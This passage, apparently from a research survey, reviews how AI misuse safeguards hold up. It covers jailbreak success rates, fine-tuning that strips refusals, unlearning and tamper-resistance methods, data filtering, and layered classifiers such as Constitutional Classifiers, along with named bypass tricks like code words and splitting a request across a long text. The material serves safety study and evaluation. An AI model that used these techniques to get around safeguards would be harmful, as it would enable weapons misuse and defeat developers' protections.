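A later Gray Swan test can be used to check this. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The table compares these results with two simple probability models. The first gives every attempt the same 4.7% chance of success. The second assumes that attacks never work on 37% of the targets and have a 7.5% chance per attempt on the rest.

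| Attempts | Measured | Same chance every time | Some targets never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The assumption that attempts are independent fits the results fairly well up to ten attempts, but badly after that. The other model fits all three results, but this is weak evidence for it because it has two adjustable numbers and only three results to match. In reality, targets probably range from easy to nearly impossible.

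Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, follow a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, twenty would have given a 98% chance of at least one success, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with the extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked, a difference that a single success rate for the model would hide.

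With a fixed collection of attacks, any mixture of easy and hard scenarios that gives a 50% success rate after ten attempts will give between 50% and 87.5% after thirty. A person who learns from each refusal could exceed 87.5%, because their thirtieth attempt may be much better than their first. The institute's experts work this way, inventing new attacks when the old ones fail.

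## Removing safeguards by changing the model

Someone who removes a model's safeguards by changing its weights only has to succeed once. The altered model will then answer plainly worded harmful requests from anyone who gets a copy. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to work every time someone uses it, and the developer can block it once it becomes known.

### Why a little training is enough

Like jailbreaks, retraining exploits the fact that safety training leaves most of a model's harmful knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of what a model can already do. An attacker can therefore retrain a model to stop refusing without having to teach it the harmful knowledge.

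*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. A reply that starts with "Sure" instead of "I'm sorry" will probably go on to answer rather than refuse. Fine-tuning that changes the first few words can therefore change the rest of the reply.

Developers may be able to deepen the effect of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well into the reply. The trained models were better at resisting attacks that supply the opening words of their reply, but this does not show that they would resist an attacker who retrains them.

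The January 2025 report also relies on a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Language models turn the text they read into long lists of numbers. In each chat model, the paper identified one pattern in these numbers, called a "direction", that controlled whether the model refused. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed this pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

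Later work has shown that refusal is less simple than it looked in 2024. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that their directions differed but shared a core. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that models represent "this request is harmful" separately from "I should refuse", so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If knowledge, recognition of harm and refusal are partly separate, an attacker can still remove the refusal and leave the rest of the model working.

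The best-known demonstrations are from 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid GPT-3.5's safeguards by retraining it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests and kept its general abilities.

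Those models are now obsolete, but the weakness remains. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found at least one highly effective attack on each.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets made models somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. A hardware chain could make its assistant less safe just by fine-tuning it on product manuals.

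### What the developer can control

How much an attacker can change a model depends on the access its developer gives. Most people who use a closed model can only send it prompts, so they can try to jailbreak it but can't retrain it.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a version of the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. The developer can therefore screen the examples, test the new version before making it available, and monitor how the customer uses it.

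Screening is not reliable, though. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, and these had much the same effect as the harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues list later methods that hide a small amount of harmful material in a mostly harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so the twenty-cent figure describes the service in 2023 and isn't evidence about the screening developers use now.

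When someone fine-tunes downloaded weights, the developer can't check the fine-tuning examples or the resulting model, because it never sees either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that rules about who may access a model also can't work when anyone can download its weights.

Section 2.4 of the January 2025 report calls restrictions on fine-tuning "infeasible" for open-weight models, because the developer can't refuse fine-tuning to someone who already has the weights. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and the threat of legal liability may deter some people, but neither physically prevents misuse.

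### Why an open release is permanent

A developer that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can replace the model for every user at once. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and those who want to exploit the flaw have no reason to.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 says that removing a model from hosting sites such as Hugging Face is enough to stop many casual users who want an easy way to cause harm. A determined person can still get the model from somebody who has already downloaded it, and even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, fits on a USB stick.

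Closed models are also at risk because their weights can leak. The January 2025 report notes that Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta released it. If a closed model leaked, its developer would lose the same controls, so closed developers also have a reason to care about protections that survive retraining.

### Unlearning

Any protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights when the developer publishes them. Hossain and colleagues divide proposed defences into those that developers apply before release, those that change the fine-tuning process, and those that repair a model after fine-tuning. Only the first kind can help once someone else has the weights.

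Researchers usually measure such defences in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program slightly adjusts the weights.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a trained model. The developer trains the model to do badly on that subject, often by scrambling its internal activity when the subject comes up, while also training it on other material so that it stays useful.

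*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, on a version of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, on which guessing would score 25%. The questions test related expert knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The researchers then ran 26 attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long, and averaged the results. The table also includes their own method, TAR.

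| Version of the model | Other subjects, before attacks | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Unlearning worked well before the attacks, and it lowered scores on other subjects by less than two percentage points. After the attacks, the RMU model regained about 86% of the biosecurity score it had lost.

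This result alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the model, because the model could have relearned it during the attacks. O'Brien and colleagues have better evidence. They protected models with circuit breaking, another name for representation rerouting, and then fine-tuned them on general text unrelated to biology. The protection quickly stopped working. The models can't have learned much about biological threats from general text, so most of the knowledge must already have been there.

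### Training against tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, applies the idea of adversarial training to changes in the weights. It goes roughly like this:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. A program makes a temporary copy and attacks it with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. The program measures how much of the dangerous knowledge the attacked copy has regained.
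4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's performance on harmless material as close as possible to what it was.
5. It repeats this with other attacks, 750 times in the weapons experiments.

If *θ* stands for the model's weights, the aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

*a* × (average danger of attack(*θ*)) + *b* × (loss of usefulness of *θ*)

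The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts. The term "attack(*θ*)" is the important part because ordinary safety training measures only how safe *θ* is before anyone has changed it.

How Tamirisa and colleagues measured danger also affected their results. They first tried to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous material worked better, and the protection eventually lasted through the whole practice attack.

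TAR kept the biosecurity score at 35.2% after attacks, much closer to guessing than either unlearning method did. But the model's accuracy on other subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions, a large loss for a company whose model has to compete with others. TAR was also less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the attacks used in its training.

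TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. This fits the explanation above, because removing refusals doesn't require teaching the model new information, as restoring missing knowledge does.

The January 2025 report's verdict on methods of this kind was that they were "nascent" and had major trade-offs. The TAR results support that.

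### Leaving the dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning material related to biological threats. They filtered such text out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a second look. A small language model then checks which of the rest are actually about the dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

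The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it had in models protected by circuit breaking.

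Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting it to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text might not gain much from the model.

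Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. In other researchers' work, filtering out toxic writing sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique but not to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. If so, filtering could keep a model from learning virology but couldn't make it refuse to write a scam email.

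Running ten thousand steps also takes relatively little computing. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anybody who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on had cost their makers over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous data might be even harder to assemble.

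The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice. A developer also has to filter the data before the main round of training, so the method can't help with a model that already exists.

### What happened when other people tested the defences

People who invent a defence tend to choose the attacks they test it against. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other teams' tests the best defences withstood several hundred.

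In their own study, they tried to make the comparison fairer. They ran nine kinds of attack on each model and searched for the settings that worked best. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its earlier score on a test of general knowledge.

That last condition matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When the researchers ignored it, one model became very willing to help, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would look dangerous on a test of refusals but be of little use to a criminal.

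Even with this condition, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Some of the 21 had little safety training, so their scores are not surprising. But five others were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, and those failed too. One of them, TAR, reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Part of the drop in accuracy came from answers in the wrong format.

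Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, and none reliably resisted the full set of attacks without making the model less useful. The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. In the best case, one called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might help a company that sells fine-tuning, since it can limit the training and screen out most of the harmful examples. They don't help with downloaded weights, because the attacker can train for longer and use more harmful examples.

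Most of the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but brief tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues did not test data filtering, so their findings are not evidence against it, and the 10,000-step figure still comes from the people who developed the method.

Defences that assume an attacker will retrain the model may not stop one who jailbreaks it instead. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning against models built to resist fine-tuning. The attack success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

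### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Developers can't rely on safeguards for open-weight models, so they need to know what their models could do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

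Refusals had masked much of the released model's ability in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, it scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the human experts' baseline. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model remained worse than experts even after extra training. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, partly because the released model hadn't refused any of the test tasks.

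Overall, the retrained model was somewhat less capable than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" either. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues thought the release added only a little risk.

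OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, so its results call for caution. But an outside organisation, SecureBio, ran some of the biology tests and found that the retrained model was about level with o3. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They also used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

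The tests are less encouraging about data filtering than O'Brien and colleagues' results. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that hadn't had those datasets cut. The two results are compatible, because halving the data is much milder than removing every document that mentions certain terms. Together they suggest a developer would have to filter strictly to get much protection.

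Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach "High". Their reassuring result applies to one model from 2025 and can't be extended to more capable ones.

### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months on benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues estimated a gap of 6 to 12 months, also citing work from 2024. Hossain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the gap was only several months, but their source was the same Epoch AI report. The near tie between gpt-oss and o3 suggests a gap of a few months in biology in the summer of 2025, at least for a model that experts had retrained for the purpose.

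The gap limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Even if a closed model takes a specialist seven hours to jailbreak, as the best-defended system in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison did, an attacker can skip that work once an open model with the same abilities appears, provided they have the hardware to run it. Strong safeguards on closed models therefore delay misuse by perhaps several months to a year or two, or longer if open models stop catching up or their developers find protections that last.

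That time may still be valuable. Wallace and colleagues recommend using it to make society more resilient to biological and cyber threats and to develop better defences for the models.

### The argument over releasing weights

The first argument for open weights is that they let people use and adapt advanced models they could not afford to train. The January 2025 report cites an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini cost $191 million, far more than most universities, companies or even governments could spend. With open weights, speakers of a minority language can train a model to work better in that language, and a hospital could adapt one for medical notes without depending on a handful of technology companies.

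Open weights also let outsiders examine a model closely. Much of the research in this section was possible only because Meta and others had published their models' weights. Without access to weights, Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't have built TAR, and Hossain and colleagues couldn't have shown how easily it fails. Some of what researchers learn from open models helps protect closed ones too, although attackers can use open models to find weaknesses that closed ones share.

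However, every open release also gives the model to people who want to misuse it, with no monitoring and no way to take it back. The clearest harm so far involves image generators. The January 2025 report cites several studies that found the release of open models such as Stable Diffusion significantly increased sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. For weapons and cyberattacks, the argument depends on marginal risk, which is hard to judge without knowing what a model can do once its safeguards are removed.

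Developers could provide much of that evidence by testing their models with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents from mid-2025 that the leading open-weight developers did this thoroughly. It also noted that Meta generally published no figures on the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. OpenAI published such tests of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

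## Filters, monitoring and layers of defence

Developers that keep a model's weights private can also put safeguards around it, which someone running a downloaded copy could simply leave out.

### The path of a request

Suppose the hardware chain uses every common type of safeguard. The visitor who wants to get into his neighbour's house would meet them in roughly this order:

1. Before he can type anything, the chain may ask him to sign in. It could also keep some features for customers it has checked, such as registered locksmiths.
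2. An input filter reads his question and may block it. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into harmful and harmless.
3. If the question gets through, the model itself may refuse because of its training.
4. While the model works on an answer, a probe can monitor its internal activity. A probe is a simple formula that takes numbers the model has already computed and estimates how likely the conversation is to be harmful.
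5. An output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off halfway.
6. Later, staff or another program may review conversations that set off a filter, and the chain may ban the visitor.

A review comes too late to stop a user seeking harmful help from getting a first answer, but a ban can stop him from asking follow-up questions. He could then open another account, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well new customers are checked.

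The filters also differ in how much of the conversation they read. Some output filters read only the answer. If the visitor gets the assistant to call the lock a "jam jar", the answer looks like advice about jars, and such a filter lets it through.

### What the 2025 report concluded

The International AI Safety Report 2025 (January 2025, section 3.4.2) calls these methods an "essential additional line of defence". It says many are simple and effective in typical use, and that few technical barriers stop companies from adopting them. But typical users aren't trying to evade the filters, and one of the report's main evidence gaps was how well the methods work against people who are.

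The International AI Safety Report 2025 still concluded that several layers protect better than one. One possible layer is a person who must approve the system's actions. This can be essential when a mistake would be very serious, but it is impractical for a chat service with millions of users, and people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much.

In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues illustrate defence in depth with stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but something can pass through the stack only where the holes line up. They write that layers "can offer much stronger protection", but the illustration doesn't quantify the difference. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited, and noted that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. The Frontier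 Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun using tests of individual safeguards to estimate the risk that remains when the safeguards work together.

### What layers can and can't promise

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If three layers fail independently and miss shares *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ of attacks, the share that gets past all three is *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃. For example, three such layers that each stop 80% of attacks would let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

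Now suppose the attacks that get past the first layer all use one trick that also defeats the other two, such as the jam-jar code. Then 20% of attacks get through all three layers, the same share as would get through the first layer alone.

Real systems probably fall in between. If one attack in ten beats every layer, and each layer independently misses one in nine of the rest, then each layer still stops 80% of attacks, but 10.1% get past all three. That is over twelve times the 0.8% predicted by multiplying the layers' miss rates.

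There is some evidence that layers fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, including filters, a safety classifier and two probes. The researchers measured how strongly the failures of pairs of defences were correlated, using φ, a statistic that is 0 when failures are independent. It was between 0.30 and 0.75 in all fifteen pairs they could measure, compared with 0.44 in the one-in-ten example above. Almost all of the correlation disappeared when they compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the layers seem to have failed together mainly because some attacks are hard for all of them to stop. The test covered only single messages to one open-weight model, with one attacking program, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems.

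If this pattern is general, adding a layer helps a lot against ordinary attacks and much less against the hardest ones. That is a problem because a determined attacker will keep looking for an attack that gets past every layer.

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get through layered defences, as they do with a single model. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts give a 55% chance of at least one success. If the company bans the attacker after five attempts, the chance is only about 4%, unless he can easily open new accounts. Account checks and bans therefore help in a way that a fourth filter might not, because they limit the number of attempts.

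Defence in depth can make an attack slower and more expensive and give the developer more chances to notice it, but it can't guarantee that every attack will fail. Nobody can calculate the combined failure rate from each layer's failure rate without knowing how often the layers fail on the same attacks.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Researchers at Anthropic published a large test of filters, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), shortly after the 2025 report's cut-off. They built an input filter and an output filter from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

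A language model without safety training first writes harmful and harmless questions and answers. Programs then translate them, reword them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another program generates new attacks. The researchers train the filters on the results, along with ordinary harmless conversations. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples. The output filter updates its score after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through without making other users wait for a full check.

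The first test was of a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part. The researchers estimated that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from this estimate. None of the 113 submitted jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

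However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Attacks are much easier to block at that refusal rate, which is too high for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal model. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The filters did far more than refusal training against these attacks. Participants had probably watered down their questions to get past the filters, which would explain the low success rate without them. The output filter caught three quarters of what the input filter missed, but showing that the two fail independently would also require knowing how often the output filter catches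 attacks that the input filter stops.

A second version used smaller models and focused on chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The attacks came from programs, which couldn't adapt to the filters as a person would. The filters raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

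Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, reports on a week-long public demo in February 2025 in which 339 people spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. The four who succeeded each needed far less time than the combined total.

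Anthropic argued that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated users who kept setting them off and retrained the filters against attacks that worked. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could also take longer than a week.

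### Universal and partial jailbreaks

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the target. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues made this choice because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a weapon took ten steps, each requiring a fully detailed answer, and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

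Here the multiplication lowers the attacker's chance of success, but it relies on the same doubtful assumption of independence. An attacker may also get by with partial answers for some steps, as Sharma and colleagues' more detailed model allows. Willison's objection is strongest for a trained chemist stuck on one step, who might need only a partial jailbreak.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the older design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two kinds of attack that beat it. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking text. Others got the model to disguise its answer, as in the jam-jar example. The researchers responded by replacing the input filter with an "exchange" filter, which reads each part of the answer together with the question that prompted it.

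This worked better but cost more to run, so the final system has two stages. A probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger, separate filter. The decision depends on both scores. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The table compares four systems. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

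| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The participants found four universal jailbreaks for the older design, after 27 hours on average, and one for the exchange filter, after 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

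The final system adds less than 1% to the computation required, compared with roughly 23.7% for the older design if it matched the figure that Sharma and colleagues reported. The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is weaker, because the tests found so few high-risk jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that attempts are independent. The researchers also changed the questions and the prizes between some of the tests.

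The refusal rate fell less than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but they measured a rate of only 0.073% when they tested the older design themselves.

In their work on probes, a probe and a separate filter agreed with each other less than two separate filters did, and combining a probe with a filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters. This is as expected from the arithmetic, since a second layer adds more protection if it works differently from the first.

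Filters may also help when attackers get past them, because disguising the request and the answer can make the answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on a set of hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less, and the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks lost very little accuracy.

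### What the safeguards cost

The 2025 report lists delays, privacy concerns and expense as drawbacks of layered protection. It also warns that safety measures may conflict with business incentives. A company pays for its own filters and loses customers who find them annoying, while most of the benefit of preventing an attack goes to other people.

Filters also wrongly refuse harmless requests, and even a low refusal rate can affect many of them. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 at a rate of 0.05%, and 44 million at the 2025 prototype's rate of 44%. If one request in a million came from somebody who wanted a weapon, there would be 100 such requests a day. Even if the filter caught all of them, 499 out of every 500 refusals at the 0.05% rate would go to harmless users.

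Chemists and biologists are also more likely to have harmless requests refused or flagged than people who want help with a cover letter. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate filters did.

The same arithmetic is why a company can't ban everyone who sets off a filter. Someone has to review the conversation first, which takes staff time and means reading what customers thought was private. Stricter account checks reduce the number of repeat attackers but require customers to hand over more personal information.

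### The enhanced safeguards of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models because pre-release tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The November 2025 update describes this as a precaution. The companies reported tighter security, stricter deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

OpenAI's system has two tiers, like Anthropic's later one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology, and a second one that uses more compute then examines them. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt instead. Detecting a topic is simpler than detecting an attack, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as a student's homework on cell division, to the second classifier.

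The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that systems with these defences can still be jailbroken. Experts outside Anthropic's prize programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system that applies two filters in stages, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### The position at the end of 2026

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026 by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and others, groups current practice into five safeguards. Filtering the training data and training the model further afterwards both act on the model. Monitoring and access control act on the service. The fifth safeguard is testing before release, which helps a developer decide whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards, but doesn't block requests. The survey covers weapons and cyberattacks by people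 who don't work for a state.

Three months later, Anthropic made such a decision. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends heavily on developers' choices, including which safeguards they use and how they test them. He announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim more broadly as ensuring that safety and security keep up with the pace of development.

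The pause may last longer than the six-week delay in the headlines, because Amodei tied the return to general releases to the quality of the classifiers, not a date. In that passage he doesn't define the standard or say how far the classifiers fell short.

A company has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own product when that costs it sales, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that the filters weren't good enough. But Amodei was arguing for new laws and hoping competitors would follow Anthropic's example, which gave him some reason to make the pause sound significant.

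The pause doesn't contradict the good results from January. A filter that misses one attack in 200,000 may be adequate for a model that provides little more information than a textbook, but inadequate for one that could guide a novice through every step. The standard for filters therefore has to rise as models become more capable, even if attackers get no better. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this, as CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

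## Evidence that AI helps with biological and chemical weapons

The International AI Safety Report 2025 (Bengio et al., January 2025, section 2.1.4) found growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers to making biological or chemical weapons, but it called AI's practical usefulness to novices uncertain and its real-world impact unclear.

### From "low" to "medium" risk

The first studies compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a chatbot. The blog post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* describes one that OpenAI ran on GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It gave randomly chosen people in each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, and set everyone written tasks about creating a biological threat. Like the post's title, the International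 AI Safety Report of January 2025 states that the models tested in the early research gave no significant improvement over the internet.

A later OpenAI test fits that summary less well. For OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), experts and novices answered questions about creating biological threats with one of three aids: the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o, or a research version trained never to refuse. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 analysis of the company's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests, reports that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with the model's help. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o would show how much the refusals reduced that help, but the analysis gives only one range for both.

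The evidence that influenced the January 2025 report came from tests of o1, which OpenAI released in the autumn of 2024. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats higher than plans written by people with PhDs 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. The expert evaluators also couldn't find some of the details in o1's plans online.

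OpenAI therefore raised its risk rating from "low" to "medium". Under its rules, a "medium" model could meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat, and a "high" model could do the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* quotes the company's explanation that it stopped at "medium" because such experts already know a lot and non-experts couldn't use the models to create biological threats. OpenAI had promised not to release a "high" model until extra safeguards had brought the risk down.

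### Were o1's safeguards on?

The January 2025 report gives the 72% and 80% figures without stating whether the model that wrote the plans had its safeguards on. If it did, any user could have got the same plans by asking. If it didn't, the figures are for a model with its refusals completely removed, which is about the most a jailbreak could achieve.

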